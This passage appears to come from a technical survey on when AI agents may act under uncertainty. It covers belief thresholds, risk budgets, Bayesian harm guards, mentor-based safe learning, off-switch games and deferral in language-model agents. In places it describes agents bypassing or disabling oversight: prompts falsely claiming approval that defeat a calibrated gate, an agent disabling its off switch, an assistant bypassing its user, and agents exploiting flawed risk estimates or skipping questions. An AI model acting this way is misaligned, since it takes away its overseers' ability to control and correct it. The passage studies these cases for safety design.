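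The main theorem of Zamir and Moses explains how this is possible:

> The probability that φ holds when the agent acts equals the agent's expected degree of belief in φ when it acts.

The expected belief equals the success rate in both cases. For Alice, it is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99. For the agent that always deletes, it is 0.81 × 1 + 0.19 × (0.09/0.19) = 0.9.

The theorem requires that the agent perform the action at most once in a run and that, at each local state, φ be independent of whether the agent acts. The analyst can meet the first condition by treating "the first deletion" and "the second deletion" as different actions. The proof groups the runs in which the agent acts by its local state at that moment. The overall success rate is the weighted average of the groups' success rates. By independence, the success rate in each group equals the agent's degree of belief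 in φ at that local state.

As with the theorem about knowledge, the result can fail when the agent chooses at random. An agent that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to delete has a degree of belief of ½ that it is not deleting, but whenever it deletes, the probability that it is not deleting is 0. The condition always holds if the local state determines whether the agent acts, or if φ is past-based, as b is.

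When the condition holds, an agent whose belief is at least p at every action succeeds with probability at least p. Conversely, an agent that succeeds with probability at least p must have a belief of at least p at some action, but such actions can be as rare as we like. Suppose the network delivers "done" in only 1% of runs. When it doesn't arrive, the agent's belief is 0.89/0.99, or about 0.899. An agent that always deletes succeeds with probability 0.9, but in 99% of runs it deletes with a belief just below 0.9.

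But the agent's belief cannot often be far below the average. Zamir and Moses prove that if the agent succeeds with probability at least 1 − δε, then with probability at least 1 − δ its belief is at least 1 − ε when it acts. By the earlier theorem, the agent's doubt, 1 − β_a(φ), is at most δε on average. If its doubt exceeded ε in more than a fraction δ of cases, the average would be higher than δε.

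Setting δ = ε gives a simpler version. An agent that succeeds with probability 1 − ε² has a belief of at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − ε. For Alice, ε is 0.1, so her belief must be at least 0.9 in at least 90% of cases, and it reaches that level in 99.1%. For the agent that always deletes, ε is about 0.32, so its belief must be at least 0.68 in at least 68% of its deletions, and it reaches that level in 81%.

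The theorem also shows how to improve a protocol, since the average rises if the agent does not act when its belief is low. If Alice does not fire after a "no", her success rate rises from 0.99 to 0.99899. If the deletion agent waits after silence, its success rate rises from 0.9 to 1, but it then deletes in only 81% of runs.

### Choosing the threshold from the stakes

Suppose that deleting a volume with a backup gains 1, deleting one without a backup loses L, and waiting gains nothing. With belief p, the expected gain from deleting is p − (1 − p)L. This is positive when

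> p > L/(1 + L)

so a loss 99 times as large as the gain gives a threshold of 0.99. The table shows the average result of two policies for three values of L.

| Loss L | Threshold | Always delete | Delete only after "done" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 99 | 0.99 | −9.00 | 0.81 |

When L is 5, the agent that always deletes succeeds with probability 0.9, which is above the threshold of 0.83. It still does worse than the agent that waits for "done", because its deletions after silence lose more than they gain. The threshold set by the stakes therefore applies to each action, and an agent that meets it only on average may do worse than it could.

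Waiting can also cause a loss, for instance if the disk is nearly full. If that loss is c, the threshold falls to (L − c)/(1 + L), which is 0.89 when L = 99 and c = 10. The option of asking an operator changes the calculation again.

No finite loss gives a threshold of 1. A company that insists on knowledge either treats data loss as infinitely worse than a full disk or, more reasonably, does not trust its probabilities enough to distinguish 0.999 from 0.9.

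### Budgeting risk over many actions

If an agent deletes 100 volumes, each with a belief of 0.99 that another copy exists, it has a 63% chance of destroying at least one volume that had no other copy, assuming the failures are independent. If L is 99, the company still breaks even on average, as the threshold implies, because it can expect 99 successful deletions and one loss. But if a single loss would ruin the company, it needs a limit on the total risk.

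The probability of at least one loss is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities, so the simplest method is to limit that sum. To keep the total within 1% over 100 deletions, the company can allow a risk of 0.01% for each, which means a threshold of 0.9999. It can also give the agent a total risk allowance of 0.01. The agent then subtracts 1 − β_a(b) for each deletion and stops when the next would exceed what is left. With the faulty backup service, a deletion after "done" carries a risk of about 0.00011, so the allowance covers 90 of them.

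This works even if the failures are not independent, but it does not limit how much the company loses at once. If all 100 backups come from the same job, the chance of any loss may be only 1%, but if that job fails, the company loses all 100 volumes.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) adds up risks in the same way for agents that use software tools. If a program can check a rule exactly, the gate uses that check. Otherwise, a judge scores the risk of each proposed action, and the gate blocks any action whose score reaches a calibrated threshold. This keeps the expected loss from unsafe actions over an episode below a chosen limit if the steps in deployment are statistically interchangeable with those used for calibration. An attacker can break this assumption, as the paper demonstrates with prompts that falsely claim someone has approved the action. The paper argues that calibration alone is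 not a security boundary.

### Whether acting requires knowledge

Philosophers disagree about whether a high degree of belief is ever enough to act on. Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, argue that you should treat a proposition as a reason for acting only if you know it. They add that if you know it and your best option depends on whether it is true, you may treat it as a reason.

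Much of their evidence comes from how people criticise each other. Suppose a chef tells an assistant to take a cake out of the oven if it is done. An assistant who takes it out without knowing whether it is done looks incompetent, even if the cake turns out to be ready. The deletion rule is a similar conditional instruction, and the agent that deletes in the lost run is like this assistant.

Hawthorne and Stanley also give the example of a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a prize of $5,000. Someone offers a ticket holder one cent for the ticket, and the holder reasons, "I will lose, so I should sell." The reasoning is absurd, even though the probability of losing is 0.9999. Hawthorne and Stanley say this is because the holder does not know that the ticket will lose. The stakes explain the absurdity equally well, because the ticket is worth 50 cents on average, and selling it for a cent makes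 sense only if the probability of losing is above 0.999998.

Another case distinguishes the two explanations. Someone has a ticket worth $2 on average and sells it for $5, reasoning that it will lose. The sale is sensible, but Hawthorne and Stanley think the reason is still bad, so their principle is mainly about reasons. They let expected value determine which action is rational, as long as anything the agent knows has probability 1.

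Stephen Schiffer objected in 2007 that people often rightly act on things they do not know. For example, someone who thinks rain is 40% likely can sensibly take an umbrella. Hawthorne and Stanley reply that this person acts on something else they know, such as the fact that there is a substantial chance of rain. If their reason had been "it will rain", they might have cancelled the walk instead. Schiffer also pointed out that people who lack the concept of probability can act sensibly under uncertainty. Hawthorne and Stanley reply that these people can rely on the underlying facts, for instance that three out of five passers-by said the restaurant was on the left.

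Later writers have tried to reconcile the two views. Weisberg's *Knowledge in Action* (2013) argues that practical reasoning has a role for both knowledge and degrees of belief. Alexander Jackson (2012) replied to Schiffer that the person with the umbrella does not fully believe that it will rain, so the principle does not apply. Sarah Moss (2018) argued that a degree of belief can itself be knowledge. Gao (2017), by contrast, rejects the principle in both directions. Scientists can properly reason from a theory they believe to be false if it is accurate enough for their purpose, and reasoning from a theory they know to be true can be unreasonable.

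In the formal model, an agent's degree of belief depends only on its local state, so the agent always knows its own degree of belief. "Delete only if β_a(b) ≥ 0.99" is therefore the same rule as "delete only if you know that β_a(b) ≥ 0.99", which removes much of the dispute. (People, by contrast, can be wrong about how strongly their evidence supports something.) Whoever writes the rule still has to decide whether the agent must know that a backup exists or only that one is probable enough.

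### Checking rules with probabilities

To state such rules formally, van der Meyden and Patra (2015), in *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, add two kinds of terms to a logic of time and knowledge. Pr_a(φ) is the agent's current degree of belief in φ, and Prior_a(φ) is its degree of belief at time 0. The deletion rule becomes

> G(delete → Pr_a(b) ≥ 0.99)

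Probabilities also improve rules that require ignorance. If m means that the volume contains medical records, the formula G(¬K_a m ∧ ¬K_a ¬m) still allows the agent to become 99.9% sure of m. The formula G(Pr_a(m) = Prior_a(m)) forbids it to learn anything about m.

The models are transition systems with a probability for each initial state and each transition. Van der Meyden and Patra prove that no algorithm can check even some very simple formulas about the degree of belief of an agent with perfect recall, but formulas about a single agent's knowledge can be checked in polynomial space. A finite system has only finitely many information sets, while an agent's degrees of belief can take infinitely many values as it makes more observations.

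Checking remains difficult under clock semantics. Checking probabilities over unlimited time involves the Skolem problem, which asks whether a sequence ever reaches zero if each term is a fixed linear combination of earlier terms. When van der Meyden and Patra wrote, this problem had been open since the 1930s. They also prove that checking becomes undecidable if formulas may multiply the probabilities of facts at different times. Such products arise when comparing sums of degrees of belief, because each degree of belief is a ratio of two probabilities and the comparison requires multiplying out the denominators.

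A time limit avoids these problems. In the running example, nothing after time 2 matters, so checking three runs is enough. Enforcing a threshold while the agent runs is much easier than checking it in advance. Like a knowledge monitor, the gate tracks the possible states, but it also gives each one a probability and rescales the probabilities after every observation so that they add up to 1. After a blank screen at time 1, the weights 0.09 for l₁ and 0.1 for f₁ become 0.47 and 0.53. This works even when no checker can determine in advance whether the agent's belief will ever reach the threshold.

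### When the probabilities are uncertain too

So far we have assumed that the probabilities in the model are correct. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guard that does not know which theory of the world is true. The guard gives each theory a probability, updates it as data arrive, and blocks actions that seem too likely to cause harm.

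Suppose "done" has arrived, and the guard is considering two theories. Under the first, which has probability 0.95, the service sends "done" only after a successful job. Under the second, which has probability 0.05, it always sends "done", so there is still a 10% chance that no backup exists. Averaged over both theories, the risk is 0.5%, so a guard with a threshold of 0.99 allows the deletion. But if the second theory is true, the risk is twenty times as high. A more cautious guard uses the highest risk under any plausible theory and blocks the deletion.

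To decide which theories are plausible, the guard ranks them by probability. It keeps a theory if that theory has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove the following:

> Let w > 0 be the initial probability of the true theory, and let α < δw. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of an action never exceeds the highest risk that a plausible theory predicts.

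The proof works because evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. With probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of the true theory never falls below δw. It then stays above α, so the guard always includes the true theory's prediction when it takes the maximum. The result requires the true theory to be among those the guard considers, but the data need not be independent. If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the guard eventually needs only the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted risk. The theorem does not specify how much data this takes.

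The experiment in the same paper shows how large the drawbacks of this caution can be. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options whose rewards depended on ten hidden bits, giving 1,024 possible theories. The game lasted up to 25 steps, but a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended it early. Even a guard given the true theory allowed many explosions with a threshold of 10% risk per step, because that risk can add up to 93% over 25 steps. A guard that averaged over the theories prevented all explosions at low thresholds but allowed many at higher ones.

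With α close to 0, the cautious guard blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With middling values of α, the guard performed about as well as averaging. The guarantee applies only when α is very small. If all 1,024 theories start out equally likely and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.00005. The open problems Bengio and colleagues list include excessive caution, the amount of computation required, and the danger that an agent learns to exploit errors in the risk estimates.

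Another difficulty is that data cannot distinguish "a backup exists" from "the records show that a backup exists" as long as the records are accurate. With a small enough α, the guard will probably keep both theories until the first false record. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guard can try to prevent the first attempt.

In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the risks, and its estimates might be systematically wrong. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a network that predicts without pursuing goals, together with a guard that uses its predictions. The guard withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much compared with withholding it. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and limiting the rise in log-odds limits the factor by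 which the odds can grow. If the permitted factor is two, an answer may raise the risk from one in a million to two in a million, or from 10% to 18%.

These small increases can also accumulate. Twenty answers that each double the odds could together multiply them by about a million. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole deployment. Keeping each answer within the first limit does not guarantee that the system stays within the second, so they have to assume that it does. For a deployment of limited length, they suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

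They call a network dangerous if its guarded deployment exceeds the overall limit, and prove that training produces such a network with probability at most C × R. Here R is the largest share of dangerous networks among untrained networks with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The proof is short once we assume that C is finite, so the usefulness of the bound depends on whether C × R is small.

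The argument that R is small is that a network could cause a large-scale disaster only by underestimating harm in many separate cases, which training never rewards. In one illustration, the network must make 100 errors for each of 100 users. If 1% of networks make any given error, and the errors are independent, only one network in 10^20,000 makes them all. But a single blind spot could cause all these errors at once, so this figure offers little reassurance. The theorem does not assume independence, but nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Testers could show that R is too large by finding dangerous networks, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

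## Deciding what the agent does when it does not know

When a knowledge monitor stops the agent from deleting a volume, the agent can wait, gather more information, ask someone, or hand the decision to another person or system. None of these is always safe. Waiting can crash a database if the disk is nearly full, a search can expose private records, an operator can give a wrong answer, and whoever takes over may know less than the agent does.

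### Comparing the options after silence

Suppose again that deleting a volume with a backup gains 1, deleting one without a backup loses 99, and waiting gains nothing. After a blank screen at time 1, the agent believes with probability 9/19, or about 0.47, that a backup exists. It can ask an operator, who can look up the backup and always answers correctly, but each question reduces the payoff by c.

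| Option after silence | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| Delete | 9/19 − 99 × 10/19 ≈ −51.6 |
| Wait | 0 |
| Ask, and delete if the answer is yes | 9/19 − c ≈ 0.47 − c |

After silence, asking is better than waiting if c is below about 0.47. After "done", the agent already knows the answer, so asking would only lower its result by c. An agent that asks only after silence averages 0.9 − 0.19c over all runs, compared with 0.9 − c for one that always asks and 0.81 for one that never asks.

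If the disk is filling up, each volume left on it may cost the company w. Asking is then better than waiting when c is below (9/19)(1 + w), which is 5.2 for w = 10. If w exceeds 51.6 and nobody is available to ask, a blind deletion is also better than waiting. The epistemic rule still forbids it, so a company that would want the deletion then needs a different rule.

The operator also has to be very reliable. Suppose the operator says "yes" with probability e when there is no backup. Acting on the answer then loses 99 × (10/19) × e on average, which cancels the benefit of asking once e reaches 1/110. At that error rate, a "yes" raises the agent's belief that there is a backup to exactly 0.99, the threshold for acting at these stakes.

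When the agent hands over instead of asking, the other party performs the action and so has to know b, like the storage service that checks for backups itself. Handing over does not help if the other party sees only the same blank screens.

### Gathering information first

The agent may be able to find the answer without asking anyone. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, argue that designers of language-model agents pay too little attention to whether the agent's evidence is ready for the decision. They borrow the term "epistemic action" from cognitive science for an action that improves the basis for a later choice, such as turning a whole Rubik's Cube to see a hidden face.

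An agent can gather missing evidence, put the evidence it has into a more useful form, or probe a system to see how it responds. The deletion agent could look in the backup catalogue, sort a confusing log by job number, or try to restore one file from the supposed backup. The test restore may be the most informative, because it can reveal a corrupt backup that every record lists as successful.

Liu and colleagues use a standard rule from decision theory to choose among such actions. For each action, the agent estimates the expected value of the decision it will make afterwards and subtracts the action's cost. It then takes the action with the highest result, where deciding immediately is one of the options.

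Suppose that the catalogue lists 80% of existing backups and never lists one that doesn't exist. Looking in it lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, and asking the operator lowers it by 0.2. Asking at once has an expected utility of 0.27, while looking first has 0.37. If the search finds nothing, the agent's belief that a backup exists falls to 0.15. The expected benefit of asking is then less than 0.2, so the agent should wait.

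The rule can rank only the actions the designer has made available. An agent without access to the catalogue cannot choose to look in it, however well it estimates the value of looking. Gathering information can also violate a requirement that the agent not know something. A search for backups, for example, might reveal which volumes contain medical records.

### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

The calculations above assume that the agent has a correct model of the system. A learning agent has to discover what its actions do, and some actions may be irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell in advance which is which.

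Suppose an agent acts for T steps and receives a reward of 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell. Its first action decides where it spends the remaining T − 1 steps. If it takes action 1 with probability p, it loses (1 − p)(T − 1) on average in the world where action 1 is the good one, and p(T − 1) in the world where it is the bad one. At least one of these losses is at least (T − 1)/2, so no algorithm does well in both worlds. A third action that left the agent where it is and gave little reward would let it stay safe but not do well.

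Most guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, for instance by being reset. Others compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current position, so an agent already in Hell counts as performing perfectly. Another approach is to tell the agent beforehand which actions are dangerous. Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor.

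### Learning from a mentor

In this model, the agent sees the current state at each of T steps and may ask the mentor, who shows what they would do in that state. The agent receives the answer before it acts. It starts with no knowledge of the environment, nobody resets it, and it never sees its rewards.

The agent's regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus its own, when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. An agent in Hell has a regret of T − 1 if the mentor would have gone to Heaven. The goal is for both the regret and the number of questions to grow more slowly than T. The agent then does almost as well as the mentor on average and asks about a shrinking share of its decisions.

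To learn from an answer, the agent must be able to apply it elsewhere. Each state is a point in a space with n dimensions, and Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

> | μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′)) | ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

Here m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and L is a constant. If the agent in state s copies what the mentor did in s′, the risk changes by an amount at most proportional to the distance between the two states. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also right for a similar spot of 3.1 mm. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far a state is from earlier ones.

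The query rule works as follows:

1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent looks through the states where it asked because they were unfamiliar, and finds the nearest one in which the mentor took the proposed action.
3. If that state is further away than a limit ε, the agent asks and does what the mentor does. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. The agent also asks at random in a small share of steps, to train the learning algorithm.

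If the algorithm proposes a deletion, the agent needs a nearby case in which the mentor deleted, not one in which the mentor waited. A proposal to wait also needs a precedent, because the method does not assume that waiting is safe.

Similarity between situations is not enough to keep an agent safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually if the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than the number of steps it takes, even if the mentor never would. Their construction divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. With 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action carries a risk of at most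 1 in 20,000, but over a million steps the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls below 1 in 10,000.

Both papers therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. For the broader of the two classes they consider, they also assume that the states do not concentrate too heavily on a few points.

### Why the questions become rarer

The proof of the 2025 result consists of three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

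The easiest problem is to predict the mentor's action when the learner sees the right answer after every step. For a simple class of policies, known algorithms make only about d log T mistakes over T steps, where d measures how complicated the class is. The first reduction gives such an algorithm only about k of the T answers, chosen at random, which raises the bound on mistakes by a factor of T/k.

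The second reduction adds the rule about unfamiliar states. The agent now makes mistakes only in states within ε of a precedent. By local generalization, each mistake adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe, so the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes. The agent also asks up to about 1/εⁿ extra questions, because it needs enough precedents to cover an n-dimensional space.

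The third reduction turns this into a guarantee about reward without changing the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into a part caused by reaching worse states than the mentor and a part caused by choosing worse actions in the states reached. They prove that the regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on added risk, provided that rewards also satisfy local generalization. A variant of the proof does not need that condition.

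It remains to choose k and ε. With k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), the number of mistakes grows roughly as T^(1/(2n+2)), while the cost of each shrinks as T^(−2/(2n+2)). Their product, the total added risk, goes to zero. Multiplying by T gives the final theorem:

> Up to logarithmic and constant factors, the regret and the number of questions both grow at most as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The exponent is always below 1, but only just below it when n is large. The table ignores the constant and logarithmic factors.

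| Dimensions n | Exponent | Share of steps with a question, for T = 1 million | T needed to bring the share down to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The theorem proves that a learner can become both safe and self-sufficient, but the algorithm would be useless for an agent whose situation takes hundreds of numbers to describe. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions the learner asks.

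### Other guarantees for agents that ask

In learning theory, the framework closest to the knowledge rule is "knows what it knows", which Li and colleagues introduced in 2008. As *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes it, the learner may decline to predict but must never predict wrongly, and it aims to decline as rarely as possible. If the learner has N candidate rules, one of which is correct, it can predict only when all the remaining candidates agree. Otherwise it declines and is told the answer, which eliminates at least one candidate, so it declines at most N − 1 times. The framework does not deal with traps, because a prediction has no lasting effects.

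*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) extends a similar idea to environments with traps. The agent has finitely many hypotheses about the environment and the mentor. It takes an action itself only if the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. The mentor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action. With an effective planning horizon of H steps, regret grows as H^(3/4) and the number of delegated decisions as H^(1/4). Regret here is relative to the best possible policy, so the agent can learn to outperform an erratic mentor.

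*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent for almost any computable environment. The agent collects its most probable theories of the world until they cover a share β of its total belief, then plans for the worst of them. It tends to defer to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this plan. Eventually the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero.

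Their safety theorem covers any event that has never happened and is simple enough to recognise. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event. The proof uses a theory that matches the real world until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. No evidence can count against this theory until the event occurs, so an agent with β close enough to 1 keeps taking it into account and avoids the event. Nobody has to define "catastrophe" in advance, but the agent also avoids harmless novelties, so the mentor would have to carry out the first deletion.

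*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains a similar result with a simpler agent. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. A mentor takes over when the agent's expected value falls to −1, and also at random times that become rarer. In the long run, the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor at fewer than T^(2/3+δ) of the first T steps, for any δ > 0.

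| Method | Setting | Performance | Use of the mentor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows what it knows | prediction without lasting effects | no wrong predictions | at most N − 1 times for N rules |
| Kosoy | finitely many states and hypotheses | close to optimal, regret about H^(3/4) | about H^(1/4) times |
| Cohen and Hutter | almost any computable environment | eventually matches the mentor, no rate | probability goes to zero |
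| Ebtekar and Cohen | almost any computable environment | matches the best mentor at all but about T^(2/3) steps | frequency goes to zero |
| Plaut and colleagues | infinitely many visible states | regret about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times |

The agents in the third and fourth rows require computations that are infeasible in general. Their performance guarantees also compare the agent with the mentor from the agent's current position, so the separate safety theorems are needed to show that the agent stays out of Hell.

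### What the guarantees take for granted

All the guarantees for environments with traps depend on a competent mentor who answers before the next step. If the mentor deletes volumes carelessly, an agent that does almost as well as the mentor is careless too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that where no almost perfectly safe mentor exists, it may be better not to deploy the agent at all. The mentor's task is still easier than a censor's because, as Ebtekar and Cohen note, a mentor has to know one safe action but need not recognise every dangerous one.

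The similarity measure also has to be right. Volumes 1041 and 1042 may have nearly identical names, sizes and owners, but only one has a backup. An agent that treats them as similar will apply the operator's answer about one to the other. Plaut and colleagues compare their assumption to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

They also assume that the agent sees the whole state, but in the running example it does not. The agent has seen the same screens in the lost and failed runs, yet an operator who can look up the backup says "delete" in one and "wait" in the other. The answer depends on something the agent cannot see, so it cannot predict the next answer from any number of past ones. A mentor can teach an agent how to judge a situation, and the agent then needs to ask less often. But if the agent lacks a fact, it has to ask every time unless the company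 gives it another way to observe that fact.

These algorithms ask questions because they are programmed to. The theory counts questions separately from reward, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding them. But a company that trains an agent to finish tasks quickly and penalises interruptions gives it a reason not to ask.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when an agent that maximises value would choose to defer. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants what is best for the human but is unsure of U. The human knows U and allows the action only if it is not harmful. Compared with the robot's best alternative, proposing the action gains

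> Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) )

The first term is the gain over switching off, and the second is the gain over acting at once. Both are positive if the robot thinks the action might help and might harm. For the deletion agent after silence, they are 0.47 and 52.1, so Δ is 0.47, the same limit on the cost of a question as before. The calculation is the same even though the robot is unsure what the human wants and the deletion agent is unsure of a fact.

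A robot that is certain that U = 1 gains nothing by proposing the action to the human instead of taking it. If it expects the human to forbid actions this good 27% of the time, proposing is worth only 0.73, and it does better by going ahead. This can be the right choice, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that it depends on only five statistics.

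One objection is that the robot's uncertainty has to be of the right kind. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives examples in which a programmer's mistake in the reward model removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argues for systems whose obedience depends on one small verified module rather than on the whole model being correct. A gate in front of the storage system is such a module.

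An agent also loses something by asking. If it believes b with probability 0.9999, it gains only about 0.01 by asking before it deletes, so it will skip the question if it would lose more than that. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes what the agent loses by asking and what the human loses by checking. It also shows that the human can learn from the agent's choice to ask, unless the agent always asks. If the agent asks only in one kind of situation, the human learns from the question which kind it is.

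The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and gives an example about deleting files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether its deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

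| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, without saying which code it has, the user's best reply is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which gives 1.75. So an assistant can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational user. If the assistant can include the type of code in its question, the user can make the right choice in every case and the average rises to 2. But Garber and colleagues also prove that the best assistant can defer less with a limited channel of communication than with none.

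*Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of this kind shuts down when it should if four conditions hold. Two of them are that the human never requests shutdown needlessly and that the agent knows what the human has observed. This last condition is hard to meet in the cases where asking helps most, because in those cases the human has seen what the agent has not.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) reports two more objections. First, an agent with another source of the same information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Second, Smitha Milli and colleagues found that when people make mistakes, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows orders. By contrast, Paul Christiano has argued that training which rewards deference could make it a stable disposition, so the agent would not have to work out each time whether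 deferring is worthwhile.

### Deferral in language-model agents

Developers have begun to build deferral into agents based on language models. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) pairs a cheap model with a more expensive one. The cheap model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. The software then computes an uncertainty score from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of that action. If the score exceeds a threshold, the expensive model reasons from scratch and its action replaces the proposal.

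They set the threshold so that the expensive model would take over about five times per episode. They tested the method on household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld) and on a grid puzzle with a key and a locked door (MiniGrid). The table shows success rates when Qwen3-80B is the cheap model, GPT-5.2 is the expensive one, and the score is perplexity, an average over the words of the action.

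| Who decides | ALFWorld | MiniGrid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap model only | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| Expensive model at random steps | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| Expensive model at uncertain steps | 80.8% | 95.0% |
| Expensive model only | 78.3% | 99.0% |

On ALFWorld, handing about 15% of the steps to the expensive model was enough to match its performance, and cost about $16 in total instead of $45. On MiniGrid, a gap of four points remained. Random handovers did nearly as well, so much of the improvement came from using the better model some of the time.

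The uncertainty score is too weak to protect against irreversible actions. When Piatrashyn and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps as correct or incorrect, an incorrect step had a higher score than a correct one only about 70% of the time. On ALFWorld, most handovers came late in an episode, after the cheap model had already gone wrong. The threshold is also the same for every action, though deleting a volume should require a much stricter one than opening a drawer.

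The expensive model reads the same text as the cheap one, so although it may reason better about a blank screen, it cannot distinguish the lost run from the failed run either. The main MiniGrid results come from a version that shows the whole grid. With only part of the grid visible, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 86.5% of episodes and Qwen3-80B in 63%, while most of the others almost never succeeded.

When a fact is missing, the agent has to stop and ask someone who can find it out. It might fail to do so and go ahead, as the agent in the inbox experiment sometimes did after compaction. Liu and colleagues propose a benchmark that would help locate such failures by testing separately whether an agent notices that its evidence is inadequate, chooses a suitable way to improve it, and uses the result. In one condition the agent would be told explicitly which action is needed, and in another the action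 would only be available. An agent that succeeds only in the first condition can follow an instruction to ask but does not recognise when it needs to.

Such a benchmark should also include cases in which the agent already knows enough to act. In the running example, a good agent asks in the lost and failed runs but not in the delivered run. An agent that asks before every deletion would get full marks on a test with only blank screens, but operators who are asked that often may start approving deletions without looking.

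## Stating obligations that depend on what an agent knows and can knowingly do

The rule G(delete → K_a b) forbids a deletion unless the agent knows that a backup exists, but it doesn't specify what the agent must do. Suppose the company adds a duty to delete the volume if it has a backup and keep it otherwise. After a blank screen, the agent knows that either deleting or waiting would fulfil this duty, but it doesn't know which, so it could comply only by luck.

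### Knowing which action to take

Planning programs of the 1980s mostly assumed that the agent knew everything relevant. Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, dropped this assumption. An agent then has to consider whether it has the information its plan requires, and how it could obtain what is missing. Moore's standard example is a locked safe. Anyone knows that dialling the combination will open it, but to open it deliberately, a person has to know which number that is. The difference lies in the order of "knows" and "there is":

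> K_a ∃x (doing x achieves the goal)
>
> ∃x K_a (doing x achieves the goal)

Only the lower formula means that the agent can achieve the goal. A plan can make that formula true partway through, for instance by having the agent read the combination off a piece of paper before dialling.

Morgenstern's *Knowledge Preconditions for Actions and Plans* (1987) studies what agents need to know to carry out such plans. An agent needs a recipe that breaks each complex act down into basic acts it can perform directly, and it must be able to identify the objects involved. The deletion agent cannot delete "the oldest volume with a backup" until it knows which volume that is.

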